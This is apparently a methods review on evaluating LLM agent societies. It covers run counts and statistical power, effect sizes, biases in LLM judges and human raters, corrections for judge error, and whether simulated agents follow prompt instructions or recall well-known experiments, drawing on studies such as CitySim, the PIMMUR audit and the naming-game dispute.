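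*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports the result of every seed. In its economies of 20 agents, control towards a target competed with a reward that drew the agents away from it. When the two were about equally strong, eight runs of one condition scored 10.0, 13.0, 13.0, 12.0, 14.6, 0.3, 10.0 and 12.0, where 0 means perfect alignment with the target. From the average of 10.6 alone, a reader could not tell that one society ended almost perfectly aligned while the other seven did not.

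If the true chance of the rarer outcome is one in eight, three runs will miss it 67% of the time, and a researcher needs 23 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Ω test does not rule out even rarer outcomes, since an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 74% chance of never appearing in 30 runs.

Researchers should therefore show every run. If the outcomes form separate groups, they should also compare how often each condition's runs end in each group, which usually takes more runs than comparing averages. Detecting a fall in the meeting's success rate from 80% to 40% with 80% power takes 23 runs per condition by the usual approximation.

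### Huge effects from small variation

The opposite problem arises when runs hardly differ. In the same economies, three conditions scored exactly zero in all eight runs wherever control clearly dominated. Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by their pooled standard deviation, so it would be infinite for two conditions with no variation, even if they differed only slightly.

de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, report a d of 10.7 for the effect of governance on agents' autonomy. By the usual convention, 0.8 is already large, and they call their main effects overwhelming in practical terms. They ran five seeds in each of three conditions, and every governed run scored higher on autonomy than every run without governance. The averages were 0.989 and 0.892 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is therefore about 0.1, and d is so large because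 the standard deviation between seeds was only about 0.009.

The runs varied so little because a formula determines most of what happens. A language model proposes a policy for influencing the population once every ten steps, but the 80 agents are not language models. Each cooperates with a probability calculated from its disposition, its susceptibility, and its accumulated exposure to influence. Autonomy is also a formula:

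autonomy = 1 − 0.18 × average of (exposure × susceptibility)

Governance blocks the most intense policies, multiplies exposure by 0.70 and makes it fade faster, so it raises autonomy by construction. In the main run, average exposure was 0.135 with governance and 1.235 without it. Putting these values and the average susceptibility of 0.55 into the autonomy formula gives scores of 0.99 and 0.88, close to the simulation's 0.985 and 0.867. If the formula's coefficient had been 0.018 instead of 0.18, the gap would have shrunk to about 0.01, but the effect size d would have stayed at 10.7 because the standard deviation would have shrunk in proportion.

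The language model had even less influence on the comparison than the design suggests. In all ten rounds of the main run without governance, the software ignored the model's proposal and chose a fear-based policy that the researchers had added as a stress test. More seeds would make the autonomy result more precise but couldn't make it evidence about how language-model agents respond to governance.

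With five seeds, no result could have passed de Curtò and de Zarzà's corrected significance test. They made 15 comparisons and corrected for them by multiplying each p-value by 15. Perfect separation gave p = 0.0079, the lowest value possible with five runs against five, and the correction raised it to 0.12. With six seeds, perfect separation would have given a corrected value of 0.03.

More runs would have been most useful for the comparison between full governance and a simpler version that only filters out forbidden policies. The full version scored 0.737 on the study's combined ethical measure and the simpler one 0.726, with d = 1.0 and an uncorrected p of 0.22. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes 17 runs per condition. Those runs would have needed little compute, since the simulation calls the language model only about ten times per run.

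## Human raters and language models as judges of the outcome

More runs make an average more precise, but they can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Scores in agent societies come from three sources. The simulator records some outcomes, such as prices, items or votes. Others come from a judge model, a language model that scores or labels text. In Project Sid, for example, GPT-4o labeled the villagers' roles. People supply the rest, usually by rating how believable the agents are, as they did for Smallville.

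### What each kind of outcome can detect

Good prose can sway a rater, but it can't bias a recorded quantity such as finishing place. In *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, Thudium, Cimini and colleagues had eight GPT-4 agents play a text version of the television show Survivor, in which players vote one another out. Two agents had a module for setting goals, two had a module for forming impressions of rivals, two had both and two had neither. Over 23 games the four designs finished in similar places (p = 0.48), although the researchers saw signs of real differences in how the agents reasoned. A rater who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the modules worked.

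Finishing position could detect other effects. In 17 games between three charismatic and three aloof players, a charismatic player won 82% of the time. However, the published module comparison leaves out agents who lost the first vote, whose result the researchers considered nearly random. If a module helped agents survive that vote, the comparison would not show it.

A recorded quantity also captures only what its designer chose to count. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The test's software passes a conversation if the final database matches the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The outcome can depend on the simulator's assumptions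 too. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues simulate the market for AI benchmarks and acknowledge that their model's structure partly defines the gap they measure between scores and user satisfaction.

A judge model can find things in the agents' text that the simulator doesn't count, such as promises or threats, and it can process far more text than people can. But its labels can be wrong if it misinterprets the text. Human ratings of believability measure whether the agents convince people, which is the right outcome to measure for a video game, but they can't show whether real people would have acted the same way.

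### Believability and accuracy

Many researchers nonetheless use believability to validate simulations. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers and found that 15 relied on subjective judgement alone. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model to evaluate its own believability.

Raters respond strongly to style. For *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people real Reddit conversations side by side with generated ones on the same topic. Participants mistook the generated conversation for the real one 39% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They made this mistake 44% of the time with Llama 3 70B and 34% with GPT-4o. When the 58 most accurate participants explained how they had spotted the AI, 82.5% of their comments mentioned style, most often tone, and 49.1% mentioned content.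 An experimenter could therefore make agents more believable by changing their tone, without changing their decisions.

A convincing conversation can also contradict the agents' stated preferences. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) describes agents that end up agreeing even though their survey answers show opposed preferences and little openness to other views. Each step looks plausible on its own, so a rater who saw only the conversation would have no reason to object.

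*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) measured accuracy directly, using 31,865 real online shopping sessions. Prompted models of the kind earlier work had called believable matched the shopper's actual action only 11.86% of the time. This is a hard test, because a person might not predict someone else's next click very well either.

Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured realism and accuracy on the same simulated responses. The main comparison used three language models to simulate responses to an experiment with 59,508 participants from 62 countries. The statistical similarity between simulated and human answers correlated only weakly with how accurately the simulated answers predicted the experiment's effects. Choosing the model or prompt that gave the most realistic answers could make the predictions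 less accurate. Li measured realism statistically rather than with raters, but the finding matters for ablations because they are also used to make claims about effects.

### Where judge models disagree with people

Judge models do best on specific questions. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), judge models labelled particular behaviours in dialogues and agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), a study of shopping assistants, they matched people's ratings of task success and relevance well but overestimated satisfaction and helpfulness.

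Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5.1. On scales with three to five options, it rated the customer-service agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did, overestimated their willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points, and rated task success 0.15 points lower than they did. The people had taken part in the conversations, which may have made them less forgiving than someone who only read them.

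If a judge model made the same error in every condition, the error would have little effect on an ablation's result. Adding 1.11 points to both versions' scores doesn't change the difference between them, unless the scores reach the top of the scale. The comparison is biased when the error depends on something the module changes.

Text length could confound the comparison, because removing a module often makes an agent's text shorter. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that early studies found judge models agreed closely with people but favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own output. Showing each pair of answers in both orders can balance out the position bias. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer may also be more informative.

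A language model judge's preference for its own output is difficult to measure because the output may really be better. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarizes earlier work with GPT-4 and Llama 2, in which models that were better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more. In most ablations the same model writes the text in both conditions, so this bias distorts the comparison only if removing the module changes how much the text resembles the judge's own.

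Sometimes researchers ask judges to assess style. The believability prompt in *Sentipolis* (2026), a simulation of agents with emotions, has the judge check whether agents are overly polite and whether the conversation is lengthy or too formal. A module that made agents blunter could score well on these items even if it did nothing else.

### CitySim's five removals

*CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) reports an ablation that only a language model judged. The researchers simulated residents of Tokyo who plan their days, choose where to go and talk to one another, using GPT-4o-mini by default to run the agents. They removed five modules one at a time, and GPT-4o rated how human the results seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

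| Version | Activity | Dialogue | Mobility | Reaction to events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 4.37 ± 0.18 | 4.23 ± 0.04 | 4.14 ± 0.15 | 4.09 ± 0.16 |
| No beliefs | 3.85 ± 0.22 | 3.92 ± 0.08 | 3.75 ± 0.18 | 3.60 ± 0.21 |
| No recursive planning | 3.72 ± 0.17 | 3.85 ± 0.06 | 3.80 ± 0.17 | 3.65 ± 0.16 |
| No long-term goals | 3.80 ± 0.19 | 3.95 ± 0.07 | 3.88 ± 0.14 | 3.70 ± 0.18 |
| No needs | 3.55 ± 0.21 | 3.82 ± 0.09 | 3.73 ± 0.16 | 3.50 ± 0.20 |
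| No persona | 3.60 ± 0.20 | 3.60 ± 0.10 | 3.72 ± 0.17 | 3.58 ± 0.17 |

The paper calls the ± figures standard deviations but doesn't say what varies. If GPT-4o gave whole-number ratings, the figures can't describe individual ratings. Whole-number ratings that average 4.37 have a standard deviation of at least 0.48 (63% fours and 37% fives), which is more than the figure reported for that average. The figures would then have to describe averages over some larger unit. Unless that unit is a whole run, they don't show how much the scores vary between runs.

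Every removal lowered every score, as one would expect if all five modules make behaviour more human. But one would expect the same result if GPT-4o gives higher scores to more detailed output, because beliefs, needs and goals all give an agent more to write about. Bougie and Watanabe describe agents without personas as bland and homogenized, so the judge could probably have recognized at least that condition by its style. They had Llama-3.1 70B rewrite outputs in a consistent format before a separate test that compared simulators in pairs, but they don't describe doing this for the ablation.

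All five ablated versions of CitySim received lower dialogue scores than all five rival simulators that GPT-4o rated on the same scale, including Smallville's 2023 design, which scored 3.96. It would be surprising if removing long-term goals really made CitySim's conversations no better than Smallville's, since Smallville's design is much simpler. The removals may have left gaps in the prompts that damaged the rest of the agent, or the judging may have differed between the two experiments.

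Some of the paper's interpretation also conflicts with its numbers. Bougie and Watanabe write that removing long-term goals caused the most noticeable decline in dialogue and mobility. In their table, these two scores fell least, by 0.28 and 0.26 points, while activity fell by 0.57 and reaction to events by 0.39.

The CitySim paper acknowledges that having GPT-4o judge GPT-4o-mini is circular and may inflate the scores, and it recommends human assessment. The circularity is a bigger problem for the paper's claims about how human CitySim seems overall than for its ablation, because the ablation's conditions presumably all ran on the same model.

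Other results in the paper allow a rough comparison of human-likeness with accuracy. Agents in six simulators answered a well-being survey on behalf of real respondents, and the researchers scored how well the answers predicted each respondent's well-being class. The simulators' accuracy ranking largely agrees with their ranking by GPT-4o's average human-likeness score (rank correlation 0.83), so the judge's scores carry some information. MobileCity is the exception, ranking second for human-likeness and fourth for accuracy. Its accuracy score of 0.21 is about what random guessing would give with five equally common classes. GPT-4o also rated MobileCity second for mobility, although its agents' commuting peaks were too rigid compared with real data.

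Bougie and Watanabe also had real data on time use, hourly travel and crowd density. Comparing each ablated version with these data could have shown whether a module made the simulated city more accurate, without relying on GPT-4o's ratings of the prose.

### An effect that exists only in the scoring

Suppose removing the planning module makes villagers' messages terser but no less cooperative, and a judge model labels each message as cooperative or uncooperative. The judge correctly labels "I'll share my wood with Klaus because his roof leaks" but sometimes mislabels "wood's by the door, take it" as uncooperative. Removing the module would then appear to reduce cooperation.

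| | Full design | Without planning |
|---|---|---|
| True share of cooperative messages | 50% | 50% |
| Cooperative messages that the judge labels correctly | 90% | 70% |
| Uncooperative messages that the judge labels correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Share that the judge reports as cooperative | 50% | 40% |

The last row follows from

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

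where sensitivity is the proportion of cooperative messages the judge labels correctly and specificity is the proportion for uncooperative ones. Without planning, this gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. The experimenter sees planning raise cooperation by 10 percentage points. More data makes the error more convincing: with 1,000 independent messages per condition, p is below 0.0001.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind in real comparisons. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known solutions. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's grades put it 12.7 points behind and Gemma 4's put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma 3. Favouritism towards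 a judge's own model family doesn't explain this, since Gemma 4 marked down Gemma 3.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people label a sample of the messages, the experimenter can estimate the judge's error rates and solve the equation for the true share:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the village without planning, this correction gives (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50, the correct value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates.

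The sample has to cover each condition separately. If the experimenter pools the villages and uses the average sensitivity of 80% for both, the corrected shares are 57% and 43%, and the false effect grows from 10 points to 14. The same thing happened in Fiedler's data, where using shared error rates for the biology answers increased Mistral Large's error from a 12.7-point deficit to a 33-point one.

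Precise estimates also require many human labels. Suppose people label 200 messages from each village, half of them cooperative, and the judge labels an unlimited number. The corrected difference between the villages then has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, by Lee and colleagues' formula. The 400 human labels alone would give an interval just as narrow.

A method called PPI++ makes better use of both by adjusting the average human label based on the difference between the judge's average on all messages and its average on the sample. In this example, that narrows the interval to about ±7 points. Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable method tested, but in biology its estimates of Gemma 3's lead, 13 to 15 points, were too high, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value.

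Correction also assumes that the human labels are right. Researchers can check whether coders at least agree with one another by having two people label the same messages independently and reporting Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement between coders can be high by chance. Two coders who each call 90% of messages cooperative would agree 82% of the time even if they labelled at random, and κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0. Bouleimen and colleagues report κ values between 0.66 and 0.75 for two researchers who sorted participants' comments into broad categories. High agreement about believability shows only that raters share a standard, so a judge corrected against their ratings would predict their opinions and not how people behave.

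*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects an answer, with intervals calculated by grouping answers to the same question. For an agent society, the calculation should group messages from the same run.

### Other safeguards

Using several judge models shows how much a result depends on any one of them. But judges can agree and still be wrong. Both of Fiedler's judges, for example, put the wrong model ahead in biology. Judges with similar training may make the same mistakes.

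Blind scoring hides which condition produced a text. This is useful because labels naming a text's author can bias judge models in either direction, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Blinding works less well if the writing itself reveals the condition. An experimenter can test for this by training a classifier to tell the two conditions apart, as *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) does for human and AI replies. Accuracy near 50% means that the classifier could not distinguish the conditions.

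High accuracy is harder to interpret because the agents may really have behaved differently. A more direct test is to write up one record of behaviour in the style of each condition and have the judge score both versions. Any consistent difference in the scores must come from the writing. Rewriting all outputs in one style, as Bougie and Watanabe did for their paired comparisons, reduces the effect of style, but the rewriting model may remove strange behaviour that the judge should notice.

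Researchers should also choose the outcome, the judge's prompt and the main comparison before they see any results. CitySim's table contains 20 comparisons with the full design, enough to support many different conclusions about which module matters for what. Bouleimen and colleagues preregistered the prediction that longer conversations would be easier to identify as AI-generated, but length had no significant effect overall (p = 0.36). When they treated each length as a separate category, conversations of eight comments were easier to identify than single comments. Because the original prediction was on record, readers can see that this second result came from an unplanned analysis and needs follow-up.

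## Whether agents follow instructions or recall known experiments

Simulated agents may behave like the people in a well-known experiment because they are following instructions in the prompt, or because the model is reproducing a result described in its training text. Even with enough runs and accurate scoring, a researcher can mistake either for behaviour that emerged from the agents' interaction.

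An ablation only partly protects against agents recalling known experiments, because recall, like a judge model's errors, cancels out only if it affects both conditions equally. A module that reports what the other agents think can also make the prompt look more like a textbook study of conformity. Removing the module removes that cue too, so the experimenter may attribute a change in behavior to the loss of social awareness when it happened because the agents no longer recognized the study.

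### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on how common these problems are. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers, published between December 2022 and May 2026. The auditors checked each study against six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
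| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to statistics the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't identify the experiment from the prompt | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with data about people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

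Of the 576 studies, 91.1% failed at least one principle and only 14 (2.4%) met all six. The table's percentages leave out studies that published too little to judge, so the auditors treat these figures as upper bounds.

This doesn't mean that 91.1% of the findings are wrong. The principles apply to studies that use agents to learn about people. The paper exempts research on how groups of AI agents behave in their own right. Such research can ignore realism, but it still has a problem if the prompt dictates the result.

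The auditors tested unawareness by giving each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They then told each model to forget the instructions, work out what the researcher intended and name the phenomenon under study. The models identified the experiment's aim in 65.2% of cases overall, about 95% for bargaining games and 25% for open-ended agent societies, though the last group had only ten studies. Recall is therefore probably a smaller problem for simulated towns than for laboratory games.

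In an earlier pilot with 39 papers, older models such as GPT-4o identified the aim in 50.8% of cases. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the set of papers changed along with the models. Running the older models on the full set of studies would separate the effect of the models from the effect of the papers.

The question also hints at the answer by revealing that someone is studying the model and asking whether the set-up replicates a social experiment. A correct answer shows that the model can identify the experiment when asked, but not that it did so while playing its part or that recognising the experiment changed its behaviour.

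To assess minimal control, the same six models judged whether each prompt steered agents towards the study's expected result. On average they flagged 50.6% of prompts, but Gemini-3.7-Flash flagged 27% and GPT-5.6-Terra 72%, so the figure depends heavily on which model is judging. On a sample of 33 simulations, agreement with human reviewers (Cohen's κ) ranged from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8. The models often flagged assigned personality traits that the human reviewers considered a legitimate way to make agents differ.

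The paper defines an instruction as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported phenomenon would plausibly disappear. The direct test is to delete the instruction and rerun the simulation, which ablates an instruction instead of a module.

### Five simulations run again

The auditors re-ran five simulations that had complete public code, made claims about human behaviour, and violated either minimal control or unawareness. Because the five were selected this way, they can't show how many of the 576 studies' results would change.

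| Simulation | What the re-run changed | Original design | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | One sentence about confirmation bias removed | 56.1% of agents believed the story | 32.8% |
| Telephone game | "As accurately as possible" removed | Messages lost meaning slowly | Messages lost meaning faster |
| Social balance | Personalities, conversation, hidden relationships, free-text opinions | 60.7% of relationships balanced | 34.4% |
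| Herding | Conversation instead of a list of others' answers | Odds of switching answers 1.54 times as high | Fewer switches |
| Network growth | Personalities and conversation instead of friend counts | A few agents with very many friends | Same broad pattern |

The fake-news re-run is the cleanest example. In the original simulation, *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), agents talked to their peers about a false story and updated their beliefs. The prompt said that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that the agent "should demonstrate a similar tendency". In the re-run, which had 30 agents, two of whom started with the story, deleting that instruction cut the final share of believers by 23 percentage points. With rephrased prompts, the gap was 16 points. Only the instruction changed, so the experiment supports the claim that it caused more agents to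 believe the story, at least for GPT-3.5 and the six stories used. The paper reporting the re-run says belief convergence "largely collapsed", although a third of the agents still ended up believing the story.

It is less clear that the agents were obeying the instruction. Belief in the story spread further with the instruction than without it. One might expect obedience to slow the spread, since the instruction told agents to distrust information that contradicted their existing beliefs, and only two of the 30 started with the story. The auditors report that agents repeated the instruction word for word in their reasoning and then endorsed the story. Without the instruction, they more often asked for independent verification. The instruction may have worked by drawing the agents' attention away from whether the story was true.

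The telephone game was also tested by removing one phrase. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) passed messages along a chain of 15 agents, each told to repeat the message as accurately as possible. Without that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster. The phrase therefore preserved meaning, but whether it counts as steering depends on the question being studied, since a person passing on directions to a hospital would try to be accurate and a person passing on gossip might not.

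The other three re-runs changed several things at once. *Large Language Models Can Achieve Social Balance* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) tested the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that relationships among three people settle into stable patterns. If Ana likes both Ben and Carla, but Ben and Carla are enemies, the group is unbalanced and someone should change their mind. The original prompt stated how each agent felt about the others and asked whether an agent's new opinion of another would be negative or positive.

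In the re-run, three agents with names and personalities talked in a group, had to infer how the other two got on, and described their opinions in free text. A sentiment analyser then classified each description as positive or negative. The balanced share fell by 26 points, and recognition is only one possible reason. An agent that hadn't worked out that Ben and Carla were enemies would see no imbalance to correct. The analyser could also have misread some opinions, and one error can be enough to make a balanced group look unbalanced. Each group involves six opinions, so an analyser that misread 10% of them would get all six right only 53% of the time.

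The auditors ablated their own principles in this simulation. Adding interaction alone made a negligible difference, adding varied profiles lowered the balanced share by 14 points, and adding unawareness lowered it by 26. Unawareness accounts for the whole drop if they added each change separately, with the effect of profiles overlapping, but for only the last 12 points if they added the changes cumulatively. Either way, the "unawareness" step also removed the stated relationships and changed the question, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of agents recognizing the experiment.

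The transcripts provide better evidence that agents recognized the theory. In the original design, agents frequently cited Heider's theory while deciding whom to like. In the re-run, an agent with two friends who disliked each other typically noticed the conflict but kept both friendships, contrary to what the theory predicts.

In the herding experiment from *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) gave an agent a multiple-choice question along with other agents' answers. The re-run replaced the list of answers with a conversation in which scripted peers favoured one answer. If agents switched answers in half of the original trials, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they switched in about 39% of the re-run trials. But a list shows the agent exactly what every peer answered, while an agent in a conversation may miss some of this information. Giving the agent an accurate summary of its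 peers' answers after the conversation would show how much of the drop came from missing information.

Network growth is the exception because its main pattern survived the re-run. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, 2023), newcomers chose friends from a list showing how many connections each member already had, and a few members became very popular. In the re-run, newcomers saw no counts and chose after chatting with every member, and a few agents again became very popular. The estimated exponents, which describe how quickly popularity falls off, were 1.90 and 2.13, a difference well within the uncertainty. The re-run had only 300 agents, compared with 2,500 in the original, so it could miss a moderate difference. Still, a simulation that fails the unawareness principle can produce a pattern that doesn't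 depend on the suspicious feature.

### What happens when the prompt names the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) varied recognition directly to test whether it changes behaviour. One test copied Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after several confederates of the experimenter all give the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. In Bose's version, five scripted agents gave the wrong answer before the model replied. The prompt either presented the task as routine or said that it was a replication of Asch's experiment.

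OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed under the routine wording. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed 83.3% of the time, often after stating the correct answer. That rate fell to 39.2% when invented symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models hardly conformed under either wording.

These results make the audit's 65.2% harder to interpret. The routine version still used the textbook line task, which a capable model could probably identify if asked, yet conformity was zero. Evidently, being able to recognize an experiment is not enough to make a model reproduce the known result.

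The experiment's name may also work as an instruction, because a model told that it is taking part in an Asch replication could infer that the user wants it to conform. Bose proposes giving the model the wrong name, such as calling a conformity task a study of anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate). If the model then shifts towards anchoring, the name is causing the shift. These tests used single agents with scripted peers, so they show how recognition can affect an agent's choice, but not how often it affects a society.

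### The naming game

The sharpest dispute over recall concerns an experiment on social conventions in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). The experiment used the naming game, in which pairs of players try to choose the same name for something. Each population normally had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five interactions, and the software shuffled the list of letters each time so that agents couldn't coordinate by picking the first one.

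The prompt described a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and didn't mention a population. Even so, populations of each of the four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama) settled on a single letter.

The populations also developed preferences that individual agents didn't show at the start. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 agents without memories chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, yet all 40 populations converged on M. The preference for M appeared once agents had a history. After two failures, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Not every model showed a clear preference. With Claude, 26 populations converged on M and 14 on Q, a split that could plausibly be chance.

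Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested whether a minority could overturn a convention. They started each population in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always chose the other. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to convert everyone else.

| Model | Population | To overturn Q, the weaker convention | To overturn M, the stronger convention |
|---|---|---|---|
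| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 | 16 |

Experiments with people have supported a threshold of about 25% for the share of committed members needed to overturn a convention. In these simulations, the threshold ranged from zero to two thirds, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations that started with Q abandoned it without any committed agents.

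### The data-leakage dispute

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that a rule in the software cuts an agent's list of words down to the last successful one, which would make convergence trivial. They also objected that the models may have learned from scientific papers how such games go. An agent that forms a convention by adapting to its partners and an agent that reproduces what it has read would make the same choices, so researchers can't tell them apart by watching their choices.

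To check what models already knew about the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed its rules to 14 of them, ten times each. They asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted the final outcome. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the labels wouldn't help, because a model could still recognize the game's structure.

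The original team, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, answer the first objection in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game and point out that agreement within pairs doesn't guarantee agreement across a population. If different pairs settle on different letters and stick to them, the population stays divided. Their original paper also describes the word-cutting rule only for the simple mathematical model used as a comparison. The language-model agents saw the full list of letters every time.

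Their answer on leakage has several parts:

- **The models weren't describing a population.** Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models whether the game involved one opponent or many, and every answer was one opponent. The advice to keep a successful choice therefore concerned two players. Followed rigidly in a population, it would hinder consensus.
- **The game has no answer to remember.** All letters pay the same, so knowing the theory doesn't tell an agent which one will win.
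- **Committed minorities succeeded.** An agent reciting the standard advice would keep the established letter.
- **Some results were specific to one model.** A memorized script wouldn't explain why Llama 3.1 abandons Q on its own, or why populations favour a letter that individual agents don't.
- **Recognition doesn't prove use.** A model may identify the game and still respond only to what the prompt says. The team concedes that this is hard to test conclusively.
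- **Models depart from the literature elsewhere.** In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, language models behave neither like typical people nor like fully rational players.

The reply convincingly answers the objection that the models were reproducing a known population-level result, but it is weaker against the more modest objection that they had learned from text how to respond to a partner's last few moves. The minority result fits this second objection well, since an agent that has learned to adapt after repeated failures will eventually give up the old letter.

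The consensus is still real if the agents' responses are learned. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaced the models with fixed choice probabilities for each state of an agent's memory and closely reproduced the original dynamics. Agents therefore don't need to know anything about populations to reach a convention. It emerges from their interaction as each agent responds to its own memory, following habits that presumably come from training. People bring learned habits to such games too. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite a study in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the equilibrium of a coordination game.

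How much leakage matters therefore depends on the claim. The source of the models' habits makes little difference if the claim is only that populations of these models form conventions and that a stubborn minority can overturn them. But matching human behaviour isn't enough to show that the models do so for the same reasons as people.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Deleting an instruction tests whether the agents produced the result because they were instructed to. Testing whether they recalled it from a known experiment requires changing the setup so that agents responding to the actual situation would produce a different result from the known one.

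| Change | If agents recall the known result | If agents respond to the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs that make the known result unprofitable | The known result persists | Choices follow the new payoffs |
| The wrong experiment named in the prompt | Behaviour shifts towards the named experiment | Behaviour stays the same |
| Invented content with the same structure | The effect shrinks | The effect stays about the same |
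| A model trained only on text older than the experiment | The effect disappears | The effect remains |

The most informative completed test comes from *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), which ran twelve open-weight models through several classic games, including the ultimatum game. In that game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, and people tend to reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the responder got 40 points for rejecting. An agent following the payoffs should then reject offers of 33 and 37 points, while one repeating the human pattern should accept them.

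The test initially couldn't distinguish these possibilities for most models, because the same model made the offers and responded to them, and few offers fell between 30 and 40. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained specifically for reasoning, set its threshold correctly. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which looks like the human threshold. Yet it had shown no threshold in the ordinary game, where recall should have been easiest. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. Because that choice fits neither the payoffs nor the human pattern, a model's failure to follow the payoffs doesn't prove that it is recalling human results.

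Another approach is to remove the features that make a game recognizable. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) ran a naming game without rewards, and populations of GPT-4o agents still reached agreement. Tanaka attributes this to each agent treating other agents' partly random choices as evidence, which lets an early accident build on itself. In groups of eight, the winning label varied from run to run. In groups of 800, a weak preference for "Cat" over "Dog" determined the outcome every time. Agreement therefore doesn't require a payoff table that the model can match to a textbook, although the model may still have learned elsewhere to repeat labels it has just seen.

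Neutral labels don't rule out the possibility that agents recognize a known experiment. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents invented words for five unfamiliar objects and agreed on one word for each within 200 rounds. The agents can't have remembered which word was supposed to win, but they may have recognized the task, which still has the familiar structure that Barrie and Törnberg worry about. Barrie and Törnberg would prefer an entirely new game. Such a game would have no human results for comparison, so researchers who want to make claims about people would have to run it with people as well.

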